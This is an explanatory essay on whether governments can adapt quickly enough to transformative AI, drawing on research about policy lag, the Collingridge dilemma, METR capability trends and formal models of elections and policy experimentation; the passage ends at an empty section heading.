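# Can political systems adapt quickly enough to transformative AI? The evidence on policy learning, electoral turnover and instability

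## The question and its terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly much faster. Holden Karnofsky, of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the term roughly this meaning in 2016. The definition is based on AI's effects, so a system can qualify without thinking like a person. Industrialisation took several generations, and the British Parliament passed its first effective factory law only in 1833, some sixty years after the first mills. If AI brings a change of that size within a decade or two, governments will have to rewrite rules on work, welfare and security while the technology is still changing.

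Political scientists, economists and lawyers have studied whether political systems can adapt quickly enough to change, most of them without AI in mind. Democracies make law slowly, partly on purpose. Legislatures debate, courts review, and most changes need the consent of several people or bodies, known as veto players. These checks protect citizens from rash or abusive decisions, but they also take time. After an election, a new government may drop a failing policy that its predecessor was unwilling to give up, or it may discard what its predecessor had learned. Technology shocks, meaning technical changes that alter jobs, risks or power faster than existing rules can handle, have sometimes led to reform and sometimes to riots or worse.

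### The pacing problem and policy lag

The "pacing problem" is legal scholars' term for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than its rules. The technology writer Larry Downes, quoted in a 2018 essay in The Bridge, held that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives nanotechnology as an example in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Around 2006 he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern the field, but fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

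Neither the slogan nor the example shows that anyone was harmed. General laws on chemicals and product safety still covered nanomaterials, and a gap in the rules does not necessarily cause harm. The essay in The Bridge, which favours light regulation, suggests that many innovators would see a "pacing benefit". Its main example is the US Department of Justice's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. The case ended in a modest settlement in 2001, and Firefox (released in 2004) and Chrome (2008) went on to challenge Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, without any help from a regulator. These events were more spread out than the essay implies, but it still gives fair warning that a slow government sometimes avoids imposing an unnecessary remedy.

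Policy lag, a more exact idea, is the time between a problem's appearance and a policy's effect. It consists of the time people take to notice the problem, decide on a policy and implement it, plus the time the policy then takes to work. To see how this adds up, suppose that in January criminals begin using a cheap AI system that phones pensioners in a grandchild's voice and persuades them to transfer their savings.

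- **Noticing.** Police log each case as ordinary telephone fraud, and each bank sees only its own losses. In October an analyst at one bank compares recordings and finds the pattern. Nine months have gone.
- **Deciding.** The finance ministry consults. Banks want telephone companies to authenticate calls, telephone companies want banks to delay large transfers, and both would like AI developers to carry the cost. An election interrupts the bill. The legislature settles on a delay for transfers fourteen months after the analyst's discovery.
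- **Implementing.** The regulator must write the technical rules and hire people who understand them, and it gives the banks time to change their software. This takes another year.
- **Taking effect.** Losses fall only after five more months, once staff have learned which transfers to hold and customers have stopped overriding the warnings.

The whole process takes forty months, and by then the criminals may have moved on to video calls. No single reform would shorten every stage. Better fraud statistics would help with noticing the problem but would not speed up the bill. An emergency session of the legislature would be useless in the first nine months, when nobody knew there was anything to debate. Elections mainly affect deciding. Implementing depends most on the supply of competent officials, which is easy to overlook because legislatures get the attention.

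### The Collingridge dilemma

Shortening the lag has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could change how it develops cheaply but does not know which changes it will want. By the time the harms are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s judged the car's most serious problem to be the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commissioners were right about the dust, but they had no way to foresee what cars would do to cities and air. By the time people could see those effects, whole economies depended on cars.

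States often lose leverage through small technical steps. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, describes what a public service must do to leave its cloud provider. Its engineers must rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace the systems that check identities, rebuild anything they had fine-tuned and retrain staff. The state keeps full legal authority over the service throughout, but it may have no practical way to leave the provider without disrupting the service.

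The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the same problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, they may impose measures that turn out useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may be unprepared. This newer version of the problem puts more weight on sudden jumps in capability, which could shorten the time between the first good evidence and the harm.

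Control can succeed despite the dilemma, because the speed at which governments learn about a technology's effects and the speed at which they lose the power to change it both vary. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut them in 1987, when the industry was large and well established, and the cuts worked. Substitutes were available and there were few producers. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to keep alternatives available, since they will often be wrong.

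### Changing course and learning

Institutional responsiveness is how quickly and how closely policy follows a change in conditions or in what the public wants. Policy learning is a change in policy made because evidence or experience changed what policymakers believed. Governments often show one without the other, so speed alone is not enough to judge whether a government is adapting.

American aid policy shows that policy can change quickly without learning. Since 1984, after nearly every change of party in the White House, the new president has rescinded or reinstated within days the rule that denies US funds to foreign groups that promote or provide abortion, presumably without new evidence each time. This is policy reversal, which means undoing a predecessor's policy whether or not new evidence called for it. It can look like adaptation if we only count how often policy changes.

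A government can also learn but be unable to act on what it has learned. Tran's term for what is missing is "authoritative corrigibility", which means that evidence can reach a body with the power to demand a response and carry out a correction. A regulator's engineers may know that a test for AI systems is obsolete but be unable to replace it, because the statute names that test and the legislature has no time to amend it. Or the regulator may have the legal power to act but lack qualified staff. Learning in this sense can also be mistaken, since officials may sincerely change their minds because of a misleading study. Researchers can observe policies far more easily than beliefs, so fewer studies show learning directly than show policy change.

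The depth of a policy change also matters. In a 1993 article on British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, the political scientist Peter Hall distinguished changes to settings, instruments and goals. A change of settings adjusts an existing tool, as when a chancellor alters a tax rate. An AI regulator might raise the threshold above which developers must report a training run from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A change of instruments introduces a different tool for the same purpose. Britain did this in 1976 when it put cash limits on public spending, and an AI regulator would do it by replacing reports with a licence that developers need before release. A change of goals alters what the policy is for, as when British governments made inflation, rather than unemployment, their main concern. AI policy would change in a comparable way if a government that had treated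 AI as an industry to promote decided that its first aim was to hold the pace of change to what workers and institutions could absorb.

Hall found that officials made most changes to policy settings and instruments themselves, with little outside pressure. Goals changed after failures piled up that the old theory could not explain, the Treasury's experts lost authority, the argument spread to newspapers and party politics, and the 1979 election brought in a government with a different theory. If that pattern is general, a permanent civil service can handle a good deal of adjustment to AI, and elections matter mainly when the goals themselves have to change. It is unclear how general the pattern is. In a 2004 study of a longer period of British policy, Michael Oliver and Hugh Pemberton found that governments often absorbed new ideas into an existing framework without replacing it.

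### Instability and turnover

Writers on this subject use "political instability" for at least four conditions that need not occur together. Policy volatility means frequent or large swings in policy, such as the repeated changes to the American rule on foreign aid and abortion under a constitution that has stood since 1789. Short-lived governments are cabinets that fall or reshuffle after a year or two. Italy has had more than sixty governments since 1946 but has remained a democracy. Unrest covers strikes, mass protest and riots. In France in 2018, the yellow-vest protesters forced the government to drop a fuel-tax rise, but the president served out his term. Regime breakdown is the collapse of the constitutional order, as in the Chilean coup of 1973. Some policy volatility may even be necessary to avoid regime breakdown, so a finding that AI will "increase instability" is hard to interpret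 without knowing which condition it refers to.

People also confuse electoral turnover, term length and bureaucratic turnover. Electoral turnover is the defeat of the incumbent candidate or party in an election. Term length is the time an official serves between elections. Members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms, among the shortest for national legislators anywhere, but usually more than nine in ten of those who seek re-election win, so short terms and low turnover can occur together. Bureaucratic turnover is the replacement of civil servants and other public staff, often after a change of government. An incoming American president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees, whereas a new British prime minister inherits nearly the whole civil service.

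Each of these plausibly affects adaptation in a different way. Defeat can bring in new beliefs and new goals. A short term gives officials less reason to start slow reforms, since the benefits may go to a successor. Staff turnover removes the people who know how the last policy worked in practice. Evidence that defeating incumbents improves government is therefore not an argument for holding elections more often.

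### How fast AI is moving

The most widely cited measure of AI's speed comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is likely to succeed at a given rate, usually 50 per cent. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Analysts fit a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time *t* rises:

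log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, and *a* and *b* are numbers estimated for each model. The 50 per cent horizon is the *t* at which the right-hand side equals zero. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the machine works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

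The time horizon currently doubles about every four months. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023. The estimate for the same period was 165 days on the older set of tasks, so some of the apparent speed comes from the change of test. METR released another update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, and there would be eleven doublings in a four-year electoral term if the trend lasted that long. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force.

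Two reanalyses examine how reliable these numbers are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to work out how human time translates into difficulty for a machine. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the increase from 3 minutes to 30 was far easier to achieve than the increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The longest horizons are also hard to measure. By May 2026 METR was warning that its task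 set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

None of this measures social impact. METR points out that its human testers, like new hires, lack the years of context most professionals draw on, and that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with a success test that a computer can apply. Models' judgement also lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of AI use inside two developers. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and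 41 times longer than Google's. This is a commentator's calculation, but its direction agrees with METR's cautions. Time horizons can also understate social impact. The imagined telephone fraud needs only a few minutes of fluent talk, which models with short horizons can easily manage, and it does its damage because calls are cheap and people trust a familiar voice.

### What "quickly enough" means

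A government adapts quickly enough if it corrects serious errors before they become irreversible. This standard is more useful than requiring it to revise the law every time AI's abilities double, which every government would fail to do and which has no obvious beneficiary. Let *L* be the policy lag for some error, and let *T* be the time from the error's first appearance to the point at which nobody can undo it without excessive expense or harm. The government is quick enough if *L* is shorter than *T*. A badly chosen reporting threshold has a long *T*, since a later rule can change the number. *T* is short when a developer publishes the full workings of a dangerous model, because copies spread within hours and no law can recall them. Regulators can also make serious errors, for example by driving away an industry that does not return.

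A government can fall further behind the technology every year and still meet this standard. The pace of AI matters indirectly. Faster adoption shortens *T* by bringing forward the moment when a country can no longer do without a system, and several problems arriving at once lengthen *L* because a legislature has only so many days. Governments can also lengthen *T* by preserving what Tran calls "retained option value", the practical alternatives that survive a commitment to a technology. A ministry that keeps a second supplier, or staff who can still do the job by hand, has more time to respond. Measuring success is harder. Tran's review of indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank found that they cover countries' resources but largely not how correction works or whether exit is feasible.

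Some errors may give no usable warning. Where *T* is close to zero, even an excellent system will correct the error too late. Policymakers then have to make the rule before the harm occurs, at the stage when, in Collingridge's account, they know least. Experts disagree about how many of AI's dangers are of this kind.

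## What formal models say about delay, experiment and changes of government

A government that responds late to a problem can make it worse. Milton Friedman worked out when this happens in *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* (1953), a chapter about attempts to smooth out booms and slumps. His argument is about timing rather than money, so it also applies to other kinds of policy. Like those of any formal model, its conclusions depend on assumptions that a real case may not meet. Neither Friedman nor most of the economists who later modelled experiments and elections were writing about AI.

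### When late action makes things worse

Let *X* be the disturbance, meaning how far unemployment, fraud or anything else would stray from its desired level if the government did nothing. Let *Y* be the effect of the policy. The public lives with the sum of the two, whose variance is

Var(*X* + *Y*) = σ<sub>X</sub>² + σ<sub>Y</sub>² + 2ρσ<sub>X</sub>σ<sub>Y</sub>

Here σ<sub>X</sub> and σ<sub>Y</sub> are the standard deviations of the disturbance and of the policy's effect, and ρ is the correlation between them. Doing nothing leaves a variance of σ<sub>X</sub>². The policy therefore steadies things only if the other two terms add up to less than zero, which requires

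ρ < −σ<sub>Y</sub> / (2σ<sub>X</sub>)

If a policy's effect is as large as the disturbance it is meant to offset, the correlation between the two must be below −0.5 for the policy to reduce the variance. Officials who push in the right direction only slightly more often than in the wrong one therefore increase it. If their timing is no better than chance, the correlation is zero and a policy of that size doubles the variance. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) describes the ideal case, in which the policy's effect and the disturbance are equal in size and their correlation is exactly −1, so they cancel out.

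Suppose layoffs rise and fall in a smooth, regular wave, and the government responds with a programme of equal size and opposite shape, but late. The correlation between the two is then minus the cosine of the lag, measured as an angle with 360 degrees to the full cycle. The programme reduces the swings only if this correlation is below −0.5, which requires a lag of less than 60 degrees, or a sixth of the cycle. The limit is two years for a 12-year cycle and six months for a 3-year one. If the lag is half a cycle, the programme doubles each swing.

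A weaker response tolerates a longer lag:

| Size of response | Longest lag that still helps | In a 12-year cycle | In a 3-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.17 of the cycle | 24 months | 6 months |
| Half | 0.21 of the cycle | 30 months | 7.5 months |
| One tenth | 0.24 of the cycle | 35 months | 9 months |

Once the lag passes a quarter of the cycle, no response of any size helps, unless it comes so late that it happens to fit the next wave. At shorter lags, a smaller response can reduce the variance more than a full one. When the lag is one sixth of the cycle, a full response leaves the variance unchanged, but a half-size one removes a quarter of it. With the forty-month lag of the imagined telephone fraud, a full response would reduce the variance only if the cycle were longer than twenty years.

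Friedman thought that monetary policy often failed the test. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) summarises his reasons: lags were long and variable, economists did not know enough about them, and politicians would favour whatever helped in the short run. Friedman wanted the law to fix a steady growth rate for the money supply instead. When researchers simulated that rule, most studies of the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s found that officials using their judgement had done better, but a study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s found that the rule would have made growth much steadier. Friedman did not think the algebra settled the matter. In a debate with the economist Franco Modigliani, published by the San Francisco Fed in 1977, he rejected as a "straw man" the claim that he had tried to prove by logic alone that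 monetary policy must be unstable.

The cycle example also assumes that officials respond only to what they have already seen. If they could forecast the cycle far enough ahead to cover the delay, the delay would do no harm. Forecasts of business cycles are poor but better than nothing, and it is hard to say whether forecasts of the harm AI will do are even that good.

### How strongly to act

Arthur Okun, who had chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers, answered the critics of active policy in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972). Okun separated two kinds of ignorance. Officials may not know how bad things will become if they do nothing. That is no reason to do less, because the same uncertainty hangs over inaction, and they should act on their best forecast. Or they may not know how strongly their policy works, in which case every extra dose adds uncertainty of its own and they should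 do somewhat less than the forecast suggests. The economist William Brainard had calculated how much less. If *V* is the standard error of the policy's estimated effect divided by the estimate itself, officials should aim to close

1 / (1 + *V*²)

of the expected gap. When the error is half the size of the estimate, that is four-fifths. When it is twice the estimate, as it might well be for a new kind of AI licence, they should close only a fifth. Brainard also showed that several instruments in modest doses are usually safer than one large dose, since the errors partly cancel.

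Policymakers have reasons to act more boldly than the formula implies. Okun cites Edward Prescott's point that a large change reveals more about how well an instrument works, which helps with later decisions. Small steps also suit some institutions better than others. Okun observes that passing a minor tax change takes a legislature almost as much time as passing a major one, whereas a central bank can easily adjust its policy in many small moves. An AI regulator with the power to change a threshold by itself could also make small adjustments easily.

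J. Phillip Cooper and Stanley Fischer disagreed most sharply with Friedman. In their 1972 model, published in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, longer lags called for stronger policy, and only unpredictable lags called for weaker policy. A mild response to recent conditions always beat a fixed rule, as long as disturbances tended to persist from one period to the next. Unlike in the cycle example, their policy begins to work, if only slightly, in the period when officials adopt it, so officials can push hard at first and ease off as the slower effects arrive. A new law usually does nothing until its start date, so the cycle example seems the better guide to legislation, while Cooper and Fischer's model seems the better guide to a regulator who can phone a company the same day. Strong early action also carries a risk, which Okun describes. Each correction may have to offset the delayed effects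 of the last, so that policy swings more and more widely, though Okun thought that planning over a somewhat longer period would remove the danger.

Friedman's algebra has no place for people who adjust their behaviour to the regulator. Igor Itkin, an independent researcher, adds them in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Agents break a rule when it pays them to, and an institution punishes them according to how many were breaking it some time ago. Without delay, the share of rule-breakers settles at a steady level *x*. That level becomes unstable once the delay exceeds

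Δ<sub>c</sub> = π / (2*Cx*(1 − *x*)*p*′)

where *C* is the cost of being punished and *p*′ is how steeply the chance of punishment rises as rule-breaking becomes more common. Beyond this delay the agents exploit each lull, the institution cracks down after many have stopped, and the cycle repeats. A response twice as steep tolerates half the delay, so a slow regulator with a hair-trigger is a bad combination.

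Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. When agents reacted at once to the current level of enforcement, their behaviour was perfectly stable without delay, but about 96 per cent of runs swung widely at delays of eight steps or more. Agents who never changed their behaviour produced no swings at any delay. Agents who learned from the punishments they had received produced swings in 66 per cent of runs at a delay of twenty steps, although their behaviour was often unsteady even without delay. In some other models that Itkin cites, delay causes no instability. These results are a reason to ask how quickly AI developers adapt to enforcement, but they cannot be used to set a safe delay in months.

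### A one-way trend

AI's capabilities have so far risen without falling back, so a trend describes them better than a cycle. On a trend, a late rule still pushes in the right direction, but it applies to a different technology from the one its drafters studied. If some measure of AI doubles every *D* months and a rule takes *L* months to come into force, the measure grows by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> in that time. The EU's AI Act took roughly 39 months from proposal to entry into force. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate in early 2025, the factor over that period is about 48. With a doubling time of four months, close to METR's current figure, it is about 860.

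The ratio grows exponentially with the lag, so even a modest cut in the lag greatly reduces the ratio. At the faster rate, each four-month cut halves it, and cutting the lag to 19.5 months would reduce the ratio from 860 to about 29.

The ratio doesn't measure harm or how badly the rule fits. A duty to report serious accidents applies to systems of any ability and may work as well in its fifth year as in its first. A rule that names particular techniques may be out of date by the time it takes effect, even if the measure has hardly changed. Some harms depend mainly on price or the number of users, and others begin once systems pass a certain level of ability, after which further doublings add little harm.

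Legislators can also anticipate a steady trend, for example by writing a threshold that rises each year. The accuracy of their forecast then matters more than how quickly they act. If they plan for a doubling every seven months and it happens every four, their forecast will be too low by a factor of 18 after 39 months.

### Waiting or trying

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *The Value of Waiting* (2025) that legislators may do better to wait if a rule is likely to meet a technology that nobody foresaw. He draws on the idea of a real option, which in finance is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A legislature that has not yet passed an AI law holds such an option and gives it up by legislating. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, since American agencies already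 have powers over product recalls and consumer protection, and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and similar documents relate to AI.

Suppose a law would cost 100 to set up, in staff and systems, and that this money could not be recovered. There is an even chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the law would prevent harm worth 240, and an even chance that it is harmless, in which case the law would prevent nothing. Legislating now is worth 0.5 × 240 − 100 = 20. If a year's wait would reveal whether the technology is harmful, the legislature could wait and pay for the law only if it is. The expected gain would then be 0.5 × (240 − 100) = 70, minus *h*/2, where *h* is the harm that a harmful technology would do during the wait. Waiting is better if 70 − *h*/2 is more than 20, that is, if *h* is below 100.

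So even a law that looks worthwhile today can be worth postponing. The result depends on how much harm a year of waiting allows. If that harm is large and irreversible, the same theory favours acting now, because the law then keeps the country's options open. Rinehart suggests that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but this is right only if detection leaves enough time to respond. Waiting also makes sense only if the legislature can still act later, which the Collingridge dilemma puts in doubt.

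Yale law professor Yair Listokin recommends nearly the opposite in *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008). He argues that if legislators can reverse a policy, they should prefer one whose results are uncertain, other things being equal, because they can drop a failure after one period and keep a success indefinitely. It can even make sense to try a policy they expect to be worse than the present one.

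An example adapted from Listokin's figures shows how being able to reverse a rule can make it worth trying. The existing rule yields benefits of 50 a year. An untried rule would yield 120 a year with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, an average of 36. A legislature that had to keep the new rule for ever should refuse it, because it would lose an average of 14 a year. If the legislature can go back after a year, it still loses an average of 14 in the first year, but in each later year it has a 0.3 chance of being 70 better off, an average gain of 21. By the end of the second year, the average gain exceeds the first-year loss.

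Slow results weaken the case for a trial. If the legislature needs three years to see whether the rule works, the trial costs 42 on average, and it takes another two years of gains at 21 a year to cover that. The finding must therefore remain valid for five years from the start of the trial. AI may change too much in that time for the finding to hold, in which case the trial would cost more than it gained.

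Both arguments use the same theory, and Listokin accepts that waiting is best when a policy is highly irreversible. When a policy is sticky but still reversible, the two considerations partly offset each other, and choosing the policy with the best average result is a reasonable guide. Listokin thinks that irrecoverable costs are the most important source of irreversibility, ahead of catastrophe and political inertia, and that most policies are easier to reverse than people suppose. Listokin recommends making reversal easier still through sunset clauses (which end a law on a fixed date), single-chamber legislatures and less deference to precedent. The examples come largely from contract law, company law and ordinary risk regulation, where a bad rule costs money for a few years, so they offer less reassurance about a mistake that lets a dangerous model spread.

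The source of the information matters as much as reversibility. Legislators can learn some things by watching, such as whether criminals take up a new tool, but they can learn how a licensing system performs only if somebody runs one. Waiting for that evidence makes sense only if another country is going first, because otherwise there will be none.

### Why a search can stop too soon

In Listokin's model, legislators know the odds and have only one new rule to consider. The political economist Steven Callander studied a harder problem, in which voters face endless possible policies and know only roughly which direction policy should move. His *Searching for Good Policies* (2011) finds that elections often lead to good policies but can also leave a country stuck with an arbitrarily bad outcome. His 2008 working paper of the same title sets out the model's mechanics.

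In the model, policies lie along a line, which for AI might run from the lightest regulation to the strictest. A jagged random curve, known as a Brownian path, gives the outcome of each policy. The curve slopes in one direction on average, so stricter rules probably mean fewer accidents, but any particular tightening may bring more. Voters know the average slope, how jagged the curve is, and the outcome of every policy tried so far. At each election, two candidates each propose a policy, the winner enacts theirs, and everyone sees what happens.

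Voters' loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal, which Callander sets at zero. Their expected loss is therefore the square of the expected outcome plus its variance, and the variance grows with the distance from policies they have already tried. If the present outcome is *o*, the average slope has size μ and each unit of change adds a variance of σ², a move of *d* units in the promising direction gives an expected loss of

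(*o* − μ*d*)² + σ²*d*

This is smallest when the expected outcome, *o* − μ*d*, equals σ²/(2μ). Voters whose present outcome is closer to zero than that keep the current policy. The rest change policy just enough to expect that value, and accept that it is imperfect because a larger change is too risky.

Callander's simulations use a slope of 1 and a variance of 4 per unit, so σ²/(2μ) is 2. Suppose the present policy gives an outcome of 5. Voters move three units, because their expected loss is then 4 + 12 = 16, compared with 25 now. If the new outcome lies between 0 and 2, they keep the new policy permanently. If it lies between 2 and 7.25, they move further in the same direction. If it falls below zero, they have overshot, and they search between the policies on either side of their ideal unless the result is close enough to keep.

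If the outcome is above 7.25, they return to the old policy. At 8, for example, they would have to move six units further to expect an outcome of 2. The expected loss would be 4 + 24 = 28, which is more than the certain loss of 25 under the old policy. They learn nothing new from running the old policy again, so they never resume experimenting. With these numbers, the first experiment has about a one in fifteen chance of ending this way.

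The search can get stuck even though nobody in the model is corrupt or misinformed. The voters know that an ideal policy exists somewhere on the line, but they expect looking for it to do more harm in the next term than they will accept. Callander assumes that they care only about the coming term. More patient voters would get stuck less often, but they still could if they discounted the future at all. In simulations with 10,000 runs for each starting outcome, the search got stuck in between 17 and 50 per cent of runs, depending on that outcome. Voters changed policy between one and a half and four times on average before they stopped.

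Voters sometimes ended up better off when they started with a worse policy. Their final losses fell sharply when the starting outcome was 10 instead of 5, because voters will return to a mildly bad policy after one disappointment but not to a terrible one. This gives some support to the familiar idea that crises help reform, though only when voters know which direction is promising.

Callander's model assumes a fixed curve linking policies to outcomes, so a given policy always produces the same result. AI shifts the curve, which makes old experience less valuable. It also makes a country less likely to stay stuck permanently, because the results of a tolerable policy may worsen until voters are willing to search again. The model fits best where the effects of policy change slowly, as in the design of wage insurance.

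In the basic version, both candidates propose whatever the median voter prefers, so replacing the government does not change the search. The 2011 article adds candidates who are unsure what voters want, and this uncertainty improves policy over time. Tim Willems explains in *Political Accountability and Policy Experimentation* (2013) that unsure candidates try a wider variety of policies, and everyone learns from the results. On this account, competition helps learning when it makes policies more varied, and how often governments lose does not matter in itself.

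### Experimenting to influence a successor

Politicians who expect to lose power have a reason to experiment that secure ones lack. Callander and Hummel (2014), in *Preemptive Policy Experimentation*, use the same jagged curve but give the two parties different goals. The present policy already gives the incumbent exactly what it wants, so it would leave the policy alone if it expected to stay in office. The incumbent cannot bind its successor, which will want a different outcome, but by experimenting it can change what the successor knows.

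The following example uses the formulas in Callander and Hummel's supplement. The slope is again 1 and the variance 4 per unit. The present policy gives an outcome of −1.2, the incumbent's ideal, and the successor's ideal is +1.2. If the incumbent does nothing, the successor will move policy by 0.4 units, for an expected loss of 5.6. This is only slightly better for the successor than leaving the policy alone, which would give a loss of 5.76.

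Suppose that before leaving office the incumbent makes a tiny change in the direction its successor favours, say a thousandth of a unit, and the outcome falls to −1.25. The successor's best further move from there has an expected loss of 5.8, so it prefers to restore the old policy, and the outgoing party keeps its ideal outcome after losing power. The chance of a result bad enough to have this effect is about one in four, and the incumbent loses almost nothing by making the change. So small a setback would hardly sway a real government, but a pilot scheme with embarrassing results could work in the same way.

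The incumbent experiments only if the parties disagree moderately. If their goals are very close, the successor would keep the policy anyway. If their goals are far apart, the successor will change the policy whatever the evidence, and the incumbent would have to accept too much harm to prevent it. Near the upper end of the moderate range, the incumbent does the opposite of what its successor would like, hoping to find by luck a compromise that the successor will keep.

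Turnover therefore helps countries learn about policy, apart from removing bad leaders, because an incumbent who might lose runs experiments that a permanent government would never have run. But the incumbent chooses the experiment for its effect on the successor, and may well hope it fails. A deeply polarised country benefits little, since each party will go ahead with its plans regardless of what the last one found.

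### Elections and risky reform

An incumbent who hopes to stay in office has the opposite incentive to the one in that model, who is certain to leave. Willems models officials who can keep the status quo, which brings a known benefit and needs no skill, or attempt a reform that brings a larger benefit but works only if it suits the circumstances and the official is competent. Neither voters nor the official can tell beforehand whether the official is competent.

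Suppose voters put the chance that the incumbent is incompetent at 40 per cent, the same as for an unknown challenger, and the chance that the reform suits the circumstances at 60 per cent. The reform then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Among failures, some come from incompetent officials and some from competent ones who were unlucky, so after a failure voters revise their estimate of incompetence to

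0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 62.5 per cent

Voters now prefer the challenger. If the incumbent had changed nothing, the estimate would have stayed at 40 per cent, and even a small incumbency advantage would have been enough for re-election. Doing nothing is therefore the safe choice for the incumbent, even when the country would gain more from learning whether a reform works than it would lose if the reform failed. Because some politicians are incompetent, competent ones also avoid reform, for fear that voters will mistake bad luck for incompetence.

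Willems finds that this caution makes elected governments experiment too little if officials and the public are equally averse to risk. But if officials are more reckless than the public, the fear of losing office is a useful restraint. Willems mentions China's market reforms as a famous experiment by rulers who faced no election, but notes that such regimes usually produce worse economic results overall.

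Dewan and Hortala-Vallve (2014), in *Electoral Competition, Control and Learning*, show that elections can also produce too much reform. An incumbent whom voters think weak avoids reforms whose failure might confirm that view, which the paper calls "fear of failure". An incumbent whom voters think able may pursue a reform that is a bad bet because success would secure re-election, which it calls "gambling on success". The gambling gets worse when an opponent can display competence in the campaign, because the incumbent then needs a success to match it. If this is right, a country's response to AI could depend as much on its leaders' standing as on the evidence, with unpopular governments leaving old rules in place and popular ones launching ambitious programmes they have not thought through.

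### When faster turnover speeds learning

Willems cites a model by Sumon Majumdar and Sharun Mukand in which leaders persist with failing policies because changing course would show that they had misjudged. A successor has no such reputation to protect, so in these cases electoral turnover shortens the deciding stage of the policy lag.

The successor may also discard policies that were working. Suppose the incumbent would keep every policy, a fraction *f* of them are failing, and the successor judges each one correctly with probability *r*, keeping those it thinks sound and dropping the rest. If dropping a failing policy gains as much as dropping a sound one loses, the change of government is worthwhile only if *r* is greater than 1 − *f*. The successor must therefore be right more than 80% of the time when a fifth of inherited policies are failing, but only more than 50% of the time when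 half are. A technology shock raises *f* by making more of the existing rules obsolete, so rapid change in AI strengthens the case for turnover even if new governments judge no better than before. But the same shock may also make policies harder to judge, which lowers *r*.

Voters can judge a policy by its results only if those results arrive before the election. In the telephone fraud case, losses fell 31 months after the analyst's discovery. A government that took office on the day of the discovery would have results to show before an election four years later. With a two-year term, the election would come while banks were still installing software, and a successor could scrap the policy before anyone learned whether it worked. Learning therefore slows when a term is too short, or implementation too long, for a policy to show results before the election.

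In Callander's model, voters learn only when a government tries a new policy, so parties that alternate between the same two policies, as American parties have with the rule on foreign aid and abortion, teach them nothing. A successor who tries a third option adds to what everyone knows, provided that officials keep records of the earlier attempts and enough of them stay to explain what went wrong.

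A new government inherits its predecessor's powers as well as its lessons. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that a successor takes over both the AI tools the previous government built and the safeguards around them, and may use both for other purposes.

Incumbents respond to the chance of defeat before it happens. In Callander and Hummel's model, leaders experiment because they are sure to leave office, while in Willems's model they avoid experiments because they might stay. Closer elections could therefore make governments less willing to experiment, even as they bring in new ones more often. The models cannot establish which effect is larger, so researchers have to measure what governments did after narrow wins and defeats.

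## Natural experiments on election defeats and term lengths

Countries that vote their governments out usually differ from countries that don't. Their economies may already have been shrinking, which is often why the government lost, and may keep shrinking whoever takes over. To separate the effect of a defeat from the effect of its causes, researchers study very close elections, where luck decides the winner. To measure the effect of term length, they study a few legislatures that drew lots to decide how long each member would serve. None of this research concerns AI, but it is the best available evidence on whether governments perform better when voters replace them or when elections are more frequent.

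### Comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats

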